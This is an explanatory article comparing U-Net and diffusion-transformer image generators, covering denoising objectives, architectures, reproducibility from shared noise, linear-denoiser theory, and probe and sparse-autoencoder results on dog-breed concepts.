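# Do U-Net and transformer diffusion models learn the same visual concepts?

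## The two kinds of network and what it means to share a concept

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two well-known families of text-to-image generators, both work this way. The neural network that removes the noise, called the denoiser, comes in two main designs. The older one is the U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. The newer one is the diffusion transformer (DiT), which cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

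Both kinds of generator can draw a Samoyed, a white, thick-coated breed of dog, but they may not represent "Samoyed" in the same way internally. This matters in practice because researchers developed many of the tools for finding, steering or removing a concept on U-Nets, while the new generators are mostly transformers. If the universality hypothesis is right, different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features, and much of this work should carry over.

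### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training takes a real image, x_0, and adds Gaussian noise, ε. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, the paper that introduced the DiT, write the noisy image at step t as

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 steps. The denoiser receives x_t and t and outputs a guess at the noise, ε_θ(x_t, t). The loss is the squared distance between the guess and the truth, ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖², averaged over images, steps and draws of noise. No term in it concerns dogs. If the network comes to represent breeds, it does so because breeds help to predict noise.

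Generation runs the other way, from pure noise to a picture. The original procedure adds a little fresh noise at every step. Deterministic samplers add no fresh noise. At each step, they solve the equation above for an estimate of the clean image, then put the predicted noise back at a slightly lower level. The same starting noise therefore always gives the same image, which is convenient for comparing models. Most systems also use guidance, which runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

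The denoiser usually works on a compressed image. The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the picture into a small grid of numbers called the latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into pixels. Stable Diffusion's VAE, which Peebles and Xie also used, turns a 256×256 image with three colour channels into a 32×32 grid with four channels, which has 48 times fewer numbers. A separate network, the text encoder, processes the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text encoder from CLIP, which was trained together with an image encoder on captioned pictures. FLUX.1 uses CLIP's text encoder and T5, a language model trained only on text.

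Newer models predict something other than noise. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use rectified flow, a form of flow matching, in which a straight line connects image and noise:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, with velocity v = ε − x_0

Here t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network predicts v. The sampler starts at t = 1 and takes small steps of size h in the direction opposite to v: x_{t−h} = x_t − h·v.

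*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, gives the general conversion between the two targets. On the straight path it reduces to ε = x_t + (1 − t)·v, so either quantity can be computed from a network's prediction of the other. The choice of target still changes how heavily training weights mistakes at each noise level. An ideal denoiser would be the same under any weighting, but real networks are not ideal. Esser and colleagues trained 61 formulations with the same architecture, data and optimiser, and ranked them by image quality and fit to the prompt. A rectified flow trained more on the middle noise levels came first, with an average rank of 1.54, compared with 2.88 for noise prediction with a linear schedule and 5.67 for plain rectified flow. The objective alone therefore affects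 the images, but this experiment did not measure whether it also affects the features inside the network.

Activations are the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer and image position. A fair comparison of activations has to match the noise level and ignore the step number, because the same step can correspond to different noise levels in different schedules. Halfway through the 1,000-step schedule of Peebles and Xie, the clean image has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise about 0.96, while halfway along the straight path both have a weight of 0.5.

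### One image through a U-Net

Researchers often study a denoiser by adding a little noise to a photograph and running the network once. They use a real photograph so that they know what the image contains. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, the VAE turns a 512×512 photograph of a Samoyed into a 64×64 grid with four channels, and a first convolution expands the four numbers at each position to 320.

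The down path then alternates between convolutions, which mix each position with its neighbours, and steps that shrink the grid from 64×64 to 32×32, 16×16 and finally 8×8. Along the way, the width grows to 1,280 numbers at each position. At the middle block, or bottleneck, each of the 8×8 positions stands for an area of 64×64 pixels, perhaps the dog's whole muzzle. The up path enlarges the grid back to 64×64, and a last convolution outputs the predicted noise.

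On the U-Net's up path, each block also receives a copy of the down-path feature maps at its own resolution. These skip connections carry detail around the bottleneck, so the bottleneck doesn't have to hold everything the network has computed about the image, and a researcher who examines only the bottleneck can miss much of it.

Small transformer blocks sit between the convolutions. Their self-attention layers let each image position draw on all the others, and their cross-attention layers bring in the prompt. In cross-attention, each image position produces a query vector q, and each text token produces a key vector k and a value vector. The position receives a weighted sum of the values, with weights softmax(q·k/√d), where d is the dimension of q and k. *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) describes convolution as extracting local features, self-attention as supplying global context and cross-attention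 as injecting the text. None of these layers changes the text vectors produced by the text encoder.

SDXL is a larger U-Net from the same family. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a version that needs only one to four steps, and counted 11 of these cross-attention transformer blocks. Each block adds an update to a running total, the residual stream. Surkov and colleagues collected the updates from four blocks rather than the totals, because they wanted to know what each block contributes. Other researchers collect the totals, so two studies of the same U-Net's activations can differ because one used updates and the other used totals.

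### The same image through a transformer

The largest DiT of Peebles and Xie starts from the same kind of latent, 32×32×4 for a 256×256 photograph. It cuts this grid into 2×2 squares, which gives 256 patches of 16 numbers each. A linear layer turns each patch into a token of 1,152 numbers, and a code for the patch's position is added. The tokens then pass through 28 identically structured blocks, each with self-attention across all tokens followed by a small network that processes each token separately. The grid size and token width stay the same throughout, so each token covers 16×16 pixels from the first block to the last. A final linear layer converts each token into predicted noise for its patch.

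This DiT is conditioned on a class label from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and takes no text. The model sums an embedding of the label and an embedding of the step into one vector, and uses it to compute scales, shifts and gates for each block, which are the same for all tokens. Peebles and Xie compared this method with other ways of feeding in the label. At 400,000 training iterations, its FID (a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) was nearly half that of a variant that appended the label as an extra token. The way the condition enters can matter a great deal even when the rest of the transformer stays the same.

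FLUX.1 is much larger and also takes text as input. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed the model from its public code because its developer, Black Forest Labs, had released no technical documentation. A 1,024×1,024 image becomes a 128×128 latent with 16 channels, and then 4,096 image tokens of 3,072 numbers each. T5 supplies up to 512 text tokens, which a linear layer projects to the same width. CLIP supplies a single vector summarizing the whole prompt, which the model uses with the step embedding to set the scales and gates.

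The tokens first go through 19 double-stream blocks, where text and image have separate weights but attend jointly. The model puts the queries, keys and values of both into one sequence, so every token can attend to every other. The tokens then go through single-stream blocks, where text and image also share weights. *RT-Lynx* (2026) counts 38 of these blocks.

With joint attention, unlike in a U-Net, the text tokens change from block to block as they absorb information from the image. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that they carry cues about the current state of the picture. A search for "Samoyed" in FLUX.1 therefore has to cover the text tokens as well as the image tokens. But transformers don't require joint attention. According to *TIDE* (2026), earlier text-to-image transformers mainly used cross-attention, as U-Nets do.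 Some differences between SDXL and FLUX.1 may therefore have more to do with how text enters the network than with convolutions.

*Redirecting the Flow* (2026) classifies Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and SDXL as U-Nets, and Stable Diffusion 3.x and FLUX as transformers. New models continue to use transformers. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with joint attention, as does NVIDIA (2026) for FLUX 3 Image Klein, a 5.6-billion-parameter model whose weights were released in October 2026. The latest release in that family, FLUX 3.1 Image, dates from December 3, 2026 (Black Forest Labs, *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026). U-Nets remain common in research. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (July 2026) tests its method on SDXL and on the transformer HunyuanDiT, and describes SDXL as a common benchmark backbone.

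### Features, probes and sparse dictionaries

An activation in Stable Diffusion 1.5 may contain 1,280 numbers, and usually no single number represents "Samoyed". Interpretability researchers instead work with features, which are directions in the space of activations that respond to some pattern, whether or not the pattern has a name. A space of 1,280 dimensions can hold at most 1,280 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent many more features if they overlap slightly and few are active at once. This is called superposition, and it would explain why a single number often responds to several unrelated things.

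Researchers use two basic tools to find out what a model's activations contain. One is a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations of a frozen model, using labels such as breed names. If the probe scores well, the activations contain the breed in a form that the probe can extract, though the network may not use that information.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, the dictionary. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024), in *Revelio*, used the TopK version on both a U-Net and a DiT. For an activation x,

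z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce ‖x − x̂‖².

In a toy example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with b = (1, 1), b_enc = 0 and k = 1. The activation x = (4, 5) becomes (3, 4) after subtracting b. The scores are 3, 4 and 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5, so only the third feature is kept, and the reconstruction is 5·(0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (4, 5), which is exact. For the activation (4, 2), the scores are 3, 1 and 2.6, so only the first feature is kept, and the reconstruction is (4, 1), with a squared error of 1. With k = 2 and the same weights,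 the third feature is kept too. Its direction overlaps with the first, so the reconstruction overshoots to (5.56, 3.08) and the squared error rises to 3.6. The dictionary learned in training therefore depends on k as well as on the model.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Surkov and colleagues learned 5,120 features for activations of width 1,280, using one activation per image position. Kim and colleagues kept k = 32 features and first averaged each activation map over the whole image, which discards each pattern's location. Feature 7 in one dictionary does not necessarily correspond to feature 7 in another, and a direction with 1,280 numbers cannot be compared directly with one that has 1,152. Researchers have to pair features by how they respond to the same images, or train a crosscoder, which is a single sparse autoencoder with one shared code for both models.

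### Four senses of "the same concept"

With these instruments, "the two models share the concept of a Samoyed" can mean at least four things, in order of how much they demand of the networks' insides:

1. Same outputs. Asked for a Samoyed, both models draw one, and from the same starting noise they draw much the same picture.
2. Same information readable. A probe can tell a Samoyed from other breeds about equally well in both networks.
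3. Matching features. One dictionary contains a feature that responds to Samoyeds, and the other contains a feature that responds to the same images with similar strength.
4. Matching features with the same causal effect. Adding or removing the paired features changes both models' pictures in the same way.

Two models can share a concept in one sense but not in another. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 are both U-Nets and can both draw dogs, but breed is much easier to read from the bottleneck of version 1.5. When Kim and colleagues trained probes on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of cat and dog photographs sorted by breed, accuracy at the bottleneck was 69.97% for version 1.5 and 56.80% for version 2.1. At a later block the gap narrowed, to 88.61% against 84.74%.

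At a low noise level, probes on the best layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the DiT identified breeds with the same accuracy, 88.61%. The tie is partly luck, since the same two layers scored 86.89% and 83.02% with more noise, but the models are close on breed information. Their features look less alike. Kim and colleagues found features for pets in similar postures or photographs with similar composition in the U-Net's dictionaries, but no such pattern in the DiT. They also coloured each image position by the three main directions of variation in the activations. The U-Net's maps picked out distinct regions of the scene, while the DiT's colours blended together at every block they examined. This evidence comes from looking at example images, with no score for how well individual features match, so it suggests, but does not establish, that the features differ between the models. Still, it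 shows that equal probe accuracy does not settle whether the models share concepts.

Features that match can also differ in their causal effects. Surkov and colleagues test a feature's effect by adding or subtracting a multiple of its direction in a block's update while the image is forming, then seeing what changes. Suppose a U-Net and FLUX.1 each had a feature that responded to exactly the same Samoyed photographs. Subtracting it in the U-Net might turn the dog into another breed, while subtracting it from the image tokens in FLUX.1 might do nothing, because the text tokens still carried the breed to later blocks. This difference would matter more than any correlation between the features for a tool meant to block a concept.

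The later tests in this ordering are stricter about the inside of the network, but they do not replace a comparison of outputs. Two models could have paired Samoyed features with the same effect and still generate very different images of Samoyeds, because everything else in the images differs.

### Why a raw comparison does not isolate architecture

Nobody chose the public models to be a matched pair. The three networks described above differ in nearly every respect that could plausibly shape a concept:

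| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DiT | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | U-Net | Transformer | Transformer |
| Parameters | 893 million | 783 million | 12 billion |
| Channels in the latent | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Condition | CLIP text | ImageNet class label | T5 and CLIP text |
| Training target | Noise | Noise | Velocity |
| Training images | Parts of LAION-2B | ImageNet | Undisclosed |

The first two parameter counts come from Kim and colleagues, and most of the details of FLUX.1 from Greenberg.

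The DiT may have tied with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on dog breeds because of its training labels. ImageNet labels more than a hundred breeds, so the DiT received the breed as an explicit input during training, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 had to learn breeds from web captions. A transformer trained on captions might do better or worse. The two Stable Diffusion versions, which Kim and colleagues describe as differing mainly in text encoder and training data, were 13 points apart at the bottleneck. Changing the data and text encoder therefore seems to have affected the score on this test more than changing the architecture did, though the comparison covers only three models.

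Confounds can also create false agreement. The DiT works in the latent space of Stable Diffusion's VAE, so a colour or texture feature that appears in both networks may come from that shared encoder. SDXL and FLUX.1 both use CLIP, and a style that CLIP represents clearly could appear in both for that reason alone. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, is another confound, since SDXL Turbo and the fast version of FLUX.1 that Surkov and colleagues studied are both distilled. Newer systems add further differences in training. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) describes joint training on images, video and audio, which no version of Stable Diffusion 1.x had.

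To settle the question, researchers could train a U-Net and a transformer of equal size on the same images, with the same VAE, conditioning and objective, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Esser and colleagues used a similar method to compare objectives, holding the rest fixed. Among existing models, those trained on ImageNet come closest to a controlled comparison of architectures, because they include both class-conditional U-Nets and the DiT. Peebles and Xie took nearly all their training settings for the DiT from one of those U-Nets, ADM. But ADM works on pixels rather than latents, and they compared image quality rather than concepts.

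## Comparing outputs: do both networks compute the same function?

The simplest way to compare a U-Net with a transformer is to compare the images they generate rather than their internals. With a deterministic sampler, each generator is a function from starting noise to image. Researchers test whether two networks have learned the same function by training them on the same images, giving them the same starting noise and comparing the results.

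### Same noise, same picture

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, which first appeared in 2023, ran this test on many pairs of models. For each pair they generated images from 10,000 starting noises and computed a reproducibility score:

RP = P( sim(x_1, x_2) > 0.6 )

Here x_1 and x_2 are the images the two models generate from the same noise. SSCD, a network built to detect copied images, turns each image into a vector, and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score is the share of pairs that pass the threshold, so 0.7 means that 7,000 of the 10,000 pairs passed. The threshold is fairly strict, since pairs above 0.4 already look very similar. Images of two different Samoyeds in different poses would probably fail.

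The main comparison used seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Six were U-Nets and one was a transformer called U-ViT. The models also differed in training procedure and sampler, but every pair scored at least 0.7. In a wider comparison of 20 settings, which included a DiT, every pair scored above 0.6. Models with similar architectures tended to agree more, so architecture does have an effect, though a small one.

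The agreement also held when the models received class labels. Two U-Nets and a U-ViT generated similar images from the same noise and class, even though one of the U-Nets, EDM, added the label to the step embedding while the U-ViT processed it as an extra token.

A high score can also come from copying. For a finite training set y_1, …, y_N, there is an exact formula for the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss:

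D(x) = Σ w_i · y_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖x − y_i‖² / 2σ²)

This is a weighted average of the training images, where σ is the noise level and closer images get more weight. At low noise, nearly all the weight falls on one image, so the sampler produces a copy of it. Two networks that reach this solution will agree perfectly without having learned anything general. When Zhang and colleagues trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 subsets of increasing size, agreement was high for small subsets, fell, then rose again as the models began to produce new images. The scores of 0.7 and above come from models that produce new images.

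Agreement is easier to disrupt in text-to-image models. Zhang and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4, which share an architecture, on one prompt about an astronaut riding a horse. With the similarity threshold lowered to 0.4, versions 1.3 and 1.4, which were trained on the same subset of captioned images, scored 0.63. The pairs among versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which were trained on different subsets, scored below 0.21. Changing the training data can apparently reduce agreement more than switching from a U-Net to a transformer did on CIFAR-10, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

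The test cannot compare Stable Diffusion 1.5 with FLUX.1. Their latents have 4 and 16 channels respectively, so no starting noise fits both.

### Two halves of a face collection

Models trained on the same images might agree because of some peculiarity of those images. To rule this out, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained a convolutional U-Net and a DiT on each of two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 portraits from FFHQ32, a collection of 32×32-pixel faces. They used the same objective, optimiser and number of training steps throughout. This is close to the controlled comparison that the public models don't allow.

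All four networks produced similar faces from the same noise. Images from models trained on different halves of the data were closer to each other than to their nearest training images, so the models were not copying. In further runs, DiTs trained on different halves produced more similar images than U-Nets did at every dataset size.

Wang and colleagues trace much of this agreement to the mean and covariance of the training images. Even a linear denoiser, which has no hidden layers and uses only these two statistics, produces similar faces from the same noise.

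To see how it works, take one pattern of pixels along which faces vary, such as the overall brightness of the background. Let x be the amount of this pattern in a clean image, with mean 0 and variance λ. The noisy image contains y = x + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. (The image keeps its full strength here and only the noise grows, which is equivalent to the earlier formula with σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t.) A linear denoiser guesses w·y, and its expected squared error is

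(1 − w)²·λ + w²·σ²

The first term is the part of the true pattern that the denoiser loses, and the second is the noise that it lets through. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best factor:

w = λ / (λ + σ²)

The denoiser shrinks each pattern by its own factor:

| Variance of the pattern, λ | Factor at σ² = 100 | Factor at σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (broad light and shade) | 0.50 | 0.99 |
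| 1 (medium detail) | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 (fine detail) | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

At high noise the denoiser keeps half of the broadest pattern and removes almost everything else. It keeps more of the finer patterns as the noise falls. The formula for all patterns together is D(x) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ), where μ is the mean image and Σ the covariance matrix. If the images had a Gaussian distribution, this would be the best possible denoiser, linear or not.

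The deterministic sampler applies such denoisers from the highest noise level, σ_T, down to zero, which multiplies the starting amount of each pattern by √(λ/(λ + σ_T²)). With σ_T = 80 and λ = 100, a starting noise with +80 of the pattern becomes an image with about +9.9. The +80 is one standard deviation of the noise, and the +9.9 is almost exactly one standard deviation of the faces. With λ = 1, the same +80 becomes about +1.0, again one standard deviation of the faces. The starting noise therefore determines how bright the background will be and how the light falls. Two random sets of 30,000 faces have nearly the same mean and covariance, so their linear denoisers turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image.

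Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Wang and colleagues sorted face images by how strongly one major pattern appeared in them and trained models on opposite ends of the range. These models agreed much less than models trained on random subsets. In the second experiment, they trained U-Nets for 250,000 steps instead of 50,000. The generated images first moved towards the linear prediction and later moved away from it. As the images moved away, models trained on different halves of the data disagreed more.

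But the linear explanation is incomplete. Agreement was better for starting noises whose images lay closer to the linear prediction, but the correlation was only 0.244, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in agreement between noises. Deep networks trained on different halves of the data also differ from each other far more than the linear theory predicts.

A richer formula does better early in training. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, start from the weighted average of training images described above, but compute a separate average for each pixel, with weights that depend only on a small patch of the noisy image around it. Because different pixels can come from different training images, the result is a mosaic rather than a copy.

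U-Nets and DiTs were trained on two disjoint sets of 10,000 images from each of four collections. After 10 to 30 passes through the data, the networks gave nearly identical images from the same noise, and the formula predicted the outputs of both designs. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the median r² between the formula's outputs and the networks' after 30 passes was 0.905 for the DiTs and 0.893 for the U-Nets. After 400 passes it fell to 0.869 and 0.866, as the images turned from mosaics into coherent faces.

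Neither formula has a feature for a nose or a dog breed. The linear one generates the same distribution for any data sets that share a mean and covariance. Levine and Weiss (2026) demonstrated this in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* with two sets of points, one with two clusters and one with three. If a U-Net and a DiT generate the same image from the same noise, they may have only these statistics in common. Evidence for shared concepts would require agreement beyond what such formulas predict.

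### Where the functions differ

Comparisons of finished pictures can also miss disagreements. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, trained two U-Nets on disjoint sets of 100,000 CelebA faces. They added a controlled amount of noise to photographs and compared the directions in which each network moved them. At a noise level of σ = 1, the directions were very similar. At σ = 0.001, their average cosine similarity was only 0.55, an angle of about 57 degrees, although the outputs still looked alike.

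The linear theory gives a reason to expect this. Models trained on different halves disagree most about patterns whose variance is close to the noise level, and at low noise these are the fine details, which need the most training data. Some of the disagreement may also be error. When Pavlova and Wei added noise below σ = 0.05, their U-Net moved images further from the clean original. The two networks trained on different halves were both U-Nets, so the experiment measures the effect of the training data. If a U-Net and a transformer disagreed by the same amount at low noise, that would not be evidence that architecture matters.

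With little training data, even small design changes affect what a network generates. Levine and Weiss trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 CelebA images and generated faces from the same starting noises. The standard version, with three downsampling steps, generated fairly realistic new faces. With four steps it mostly reproduced training images, and with two it generated badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels blurred the faces, and changing how the convolutions treat the image border also changed the results greatly. Neither the number of channels nor the border treatment affects how much of the image each output pixel can depend on.

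These results are consistent with the agreement on CIFAR-10. In the face experiments of Wang and colleagues, networks trained on 1,000 images or fewer largely copied them, so Levine and Weiss were working close to the boundary where a small change can determine whether a network copies or generalises. They did not test a transformer. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, used only U-Nets because they consider controlled comparisons of architectures "delicate".

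Zhang and colleagues did find one task on which the two designs differ more: inpainting, or filling in a missing part of an image. After each ordinary denoising step, their sampler estimates the clean image, measures how far it departs from the visible pixels and adjusts the noisy image to reduce the mismatch. They removed all randomness from the procedure and tested five U-Nets, a DiT and a U-ViT, all trained on CIFAR-10. Agreement stayed high within each design but dropped between U-Nets and transformers. The size of the drop depended on the image, with scores between designs staying above 0.5 for one image and falling below 0.3 for another. A larger missing area also reduced agreement.

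They offer two conjectures. One is that U-Nets and transformers agree only on familiar inputs, and the partly corrected images look unlike anything the networks saw in training. The other is that the networks have similar outputs but different derivatives. The sampler needs derivatives because it decides how to adjust the noisy image by calculating how the denoiser's output would respond to small changes in its input. Functions with almost the same values can have very different derivatives. For example, x and x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second varies between −9 and 11. Ordinary sampling uses only the values, so it would not reveal such a difference.

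A separate experiment by An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, supports the conjecture about derivatives. They examined the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern that, when added faintly to the input, changes the output by the same pattern multiplied by a number, its eigenvalue. For the linear denoiser above, the eigenvectors are the patterns along which faces vary, and the eigenvalues are the factors λ/(λ + σ²).

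Kadkhodaie and colleagues had earlier found that the eigenvectors of a simple U-Net are harmonic patterns, meaning waves that adapt to the shapes in the image and become finer as the eigenvalue falls. An and colleagues found similar waves in a standard U-Net trained on 100,000 images. The eigenvectors of a DiT that used the same amount of computation were instead sparse, random-looking patterns, whether it had trained on 10 images or 100,000. Yet with 100,000 training images, the two networks removed noise about equally well. An and colleagues compared the eigenvectors by eye and did not test inpainting, so the derivatives are a plausible but unproven explanation for the drop in agreement.

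They also looked for what the DiT has in place of harmonic patterns, and found that its attention was local. As the training set grew from 10 to 100,000 images, each token attended more to its neighbours. To test whether this locality matters, they restricted attention in the first six of the DiT's twelve layers to small windows around each token. The gap between its accuracy on training images and on new images shrank on all six data sets they tried. The generated pictures also improved with 10,000 training images, but with 100,000 they were about as good as before or slightly worse.

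A convolution is local by construction, while the DiT learned to be local from data. Their shared locality would explain why the patch formula of Hunt and colleagues predicts the outputs of both designs.

### Why equal outputs leave the features open

Suppose that a U-Net and a transformer computed exactly the same function, derivatives included. Their features could still differ. The simplest example is a linear network with one hidden layer, which turns the input x into hidden units h = Bx and the hidden units into the output Ah. The whole network computes ABx. For any invertible matrix R,

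AB = (AR⁻¹)(RB)

A second network with weights RB and AR⁻¹ has different hidden units, Rh, and the same output for every input.

If a broad pattern has variance 4 and a fine pattern has variance 0.25, the best linear denoiser at noise variance σ² = 1 multiplies their amplitudes by 0.8 and 0.2. One network could give each pattern its own hidden unit. A noisy image with broad amplitude 3 and fine amplitude 1 then produces hidden values (3, 1) and output (2.4, 0.2). Another network could store the sum and difference of the amplitudes, (4, 2). It computes the broad output as 0.4·4 + 0.4·2 = 2.4 and the fine output as 0.1·4 − 0.1·2 = 0.2. The outputs are the same, but only the first network has a unit that responds to the broad pattern alone.

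The difference matters for controlling the network. Raising the first hidden unit by 1 changes only the broad pattern in the first network, by 0.8. In the second network, it changes both patterns, by 0.4 and 0.1. An edit designed for one network would therefore have side effects in the other, and comparing their ordinary outputs would not reveal this.

Diffusion models agree so well partly because their starting noise has the same coordinates as the image, and the training data determine the ideal prediction for every noisy input. Other generators, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs), turn a random code into an image. Wang and colleagues point out that one can rotate the space of codes and adjust the network to match, and it will still generate the same range of images, but from different codes. Two GANs therefore need not produce the same image from the same code, and Zhang and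 colleagues found that they rarely do. In diffusion models, nothing comparable fixes the coordinates of the hidden layers.

The nonlinear steps in real denoisers rule out most exact swaps of this kind, because mixing two units before such a step generally changes the result. But a U-Net and a DiT don't have corresponding layers, so their features need not match.

In the linear example, the two networks hold the same information, so a probe that reads the broad pattern from (3, 1) needs only different weights to read it from (4, 2). But networks can compute the same function without holding the same information. Adding a third hidden unit that responds to another property of the input, with an output weight of zero, would leave a network's outputs and derivatives unchanged. A probe could now read that property from its hidden layer, though the property may be missing from the other network's.

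## Reading information out of each network with probes

Two networks can generate the same images while their hidden layers hold different information. A probe tests for that information directly in the hidden layers. If a probe can distinguish a Samoyed from a Keeshond, another thick-coated breed, then the activations contain information about the difference in some form.

### How to compare two networks

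Researchers start with labelled photographs, add a fixed amount of noise to each and run the denoiser once with its weights frozen. They record the activations at one layer, train the probe to predict the labels from them, and measure its accuracy on photographs that played no part in the training. They repeat this for other layers and noise levels. The score of a model M is its best result,

A(M) = max over ℓ and σ of acc(M, ℓ, σ)

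where ℓ is the layer and σ the noise level. Researchers should choose ℓ and σ on a separate validation set, because otherwise a network with more layers gets more chances at a lucky score.

Comparing layers at equal depth can mislead. Kim and colleagues trained probes on Oxford-IIIT Pet using layers from the middle of each network, which are the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net and block 14 of a 28-block DiT. The probe on block 14 scored almost 19 points higher than the one on the bottleneck. But a probe on the second block of the U-Net's up path did as well as the one on block 14, so the U-Net has about as much readable breed information, in a later layer.

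Even a network's best score depends on which activations researchers test, so a network can score poorly because they left out its most useful ones. Meng, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features* that most earlier work on U-Nets considered only the activations that pass from one module to the next. With only those activations, SDXL did no better than the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 at matching parts of objects between photographs. The team got better results by also searching inside the U-Nets' small transformer blocks.

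### Breed information in three U-Nets and a DiT

Kim and colleagues used a 40-million-parameter probe with four convolutional layers, a pooling step and a final layer that outputs the class. They gave Stable Diffusion an empty prompt. When they instead had CLIP guess the breed and put the guess in the prompt, the text supplied much of the answer, and accuracy at the bottleneck rose from 69.97% to 85.25%.

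Besides the DiT and two versions of Stable Diffusion, they tested DeepFloyd IF, a U-Net that works on pixels instead of latents. These are the results for the best layer of each model, at two of its 1,000 noise steps:

| Model | Denoiser | Accuracy at step 25 | Accuracy at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | 88.61% | 86.89% |
| DiT | Transformer | 88.61% | 83.02% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | U-Net | 84.74% | 81.77% |
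| DeepFloyd IF | U-Net | 84.08% | 76.09% |

At step 25, the two versions of Stable Diffusion are 3.87 points apart, while version 1.5 and the DiT are tied. The standard test set has about 3,700 photographs, so each score has a sampling error of about one point either way. The gap between the two U-Nets is therefore probably real, but version 1.5 and the DiT could still differ slightly. The DiT was also trained on breed labels, which confounds its comparison with the U-Nets.

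The DiT lost more accuracy than Stable Diffusion 1.5 when the noise increased, but less than DeepFloyd IF. Part of the DiT's loss may come from the noise schedules. Under the standard schedules, the weight of the noise rises from about 0.10 at step 25 to about 0.59 at step 200 for the DiT, and from about 0.15 to about 0.50 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The DiT therefore received cleaner images than Stable Diffusion 1.5 at step 25 and noisier ones at step 200.

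The best layer also depends on the task. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the second up-path block scored 19 points higher than the bottleneck on pets and 13 points higher on FGVC-Aircraft, a set of photographs sorted by aircraft model. On Caltech-101, which has ordinary categories such as elephants and sailing ships, the two layers scored 87.72% and 87.59%. Kim and colleagues suggest that coarse shape is enough to separate such categories and that the bottleneck encodes this shape compactly. They probed the DiT only on pets, so its tie with the U-Net may not extend to other subjects.

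A probe with 40 million parameters can also do some of the recognition itself. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether they are equal. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, while a small network with a hidden layer can get all four because it can compute the comparison itself. This is a particular concern at low noise, where the denoiser's input is almost the clean photograph and a strong enough classifier could recognise the breed from it. The large differences between layers show that this probe cannot recover everything from every activation. Training the same probe on the raw latent would show how much the denoiser adds.

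### Breed purity in the sparse dictionaries

Kim and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations, with 81,920 features for Stable Diffusion and 73,728 for the DiT. To measure how closely the features follow breeds, they took the 1,000 most active features in each dictionary and found the ten photographs that activated each one most. They then computed the standard deviation of the breeds' class numbers for each feature and averaged it:

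σ_label = (1/1000) · Σ_f sd(c_f1, …, c_f10)

where c_f1 is the class number of the first photograph for feature f, and so on. A feature that responds only to Samoyeds scores 0. The average was 8.59 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 9.05 for block 14 of the DiT and 9.67 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Here too the two U-Nets differ more from each other than version 1.5 does from the DiT.

This label spread is a crude measure, because the class numbers have no visual meaning. If nine of a feature's ten photographs show breed 5 and one shows breed 35, the standard deviation is 9. If five show breed 5 and five show breed 6, it is only 0.5, although that feature is less specific. Ten photographs drawn at random from the 37 breeds in Oxford-IIIT Pet would score about 10, so all three dictionaries are much closer to chance than to perfect purity.

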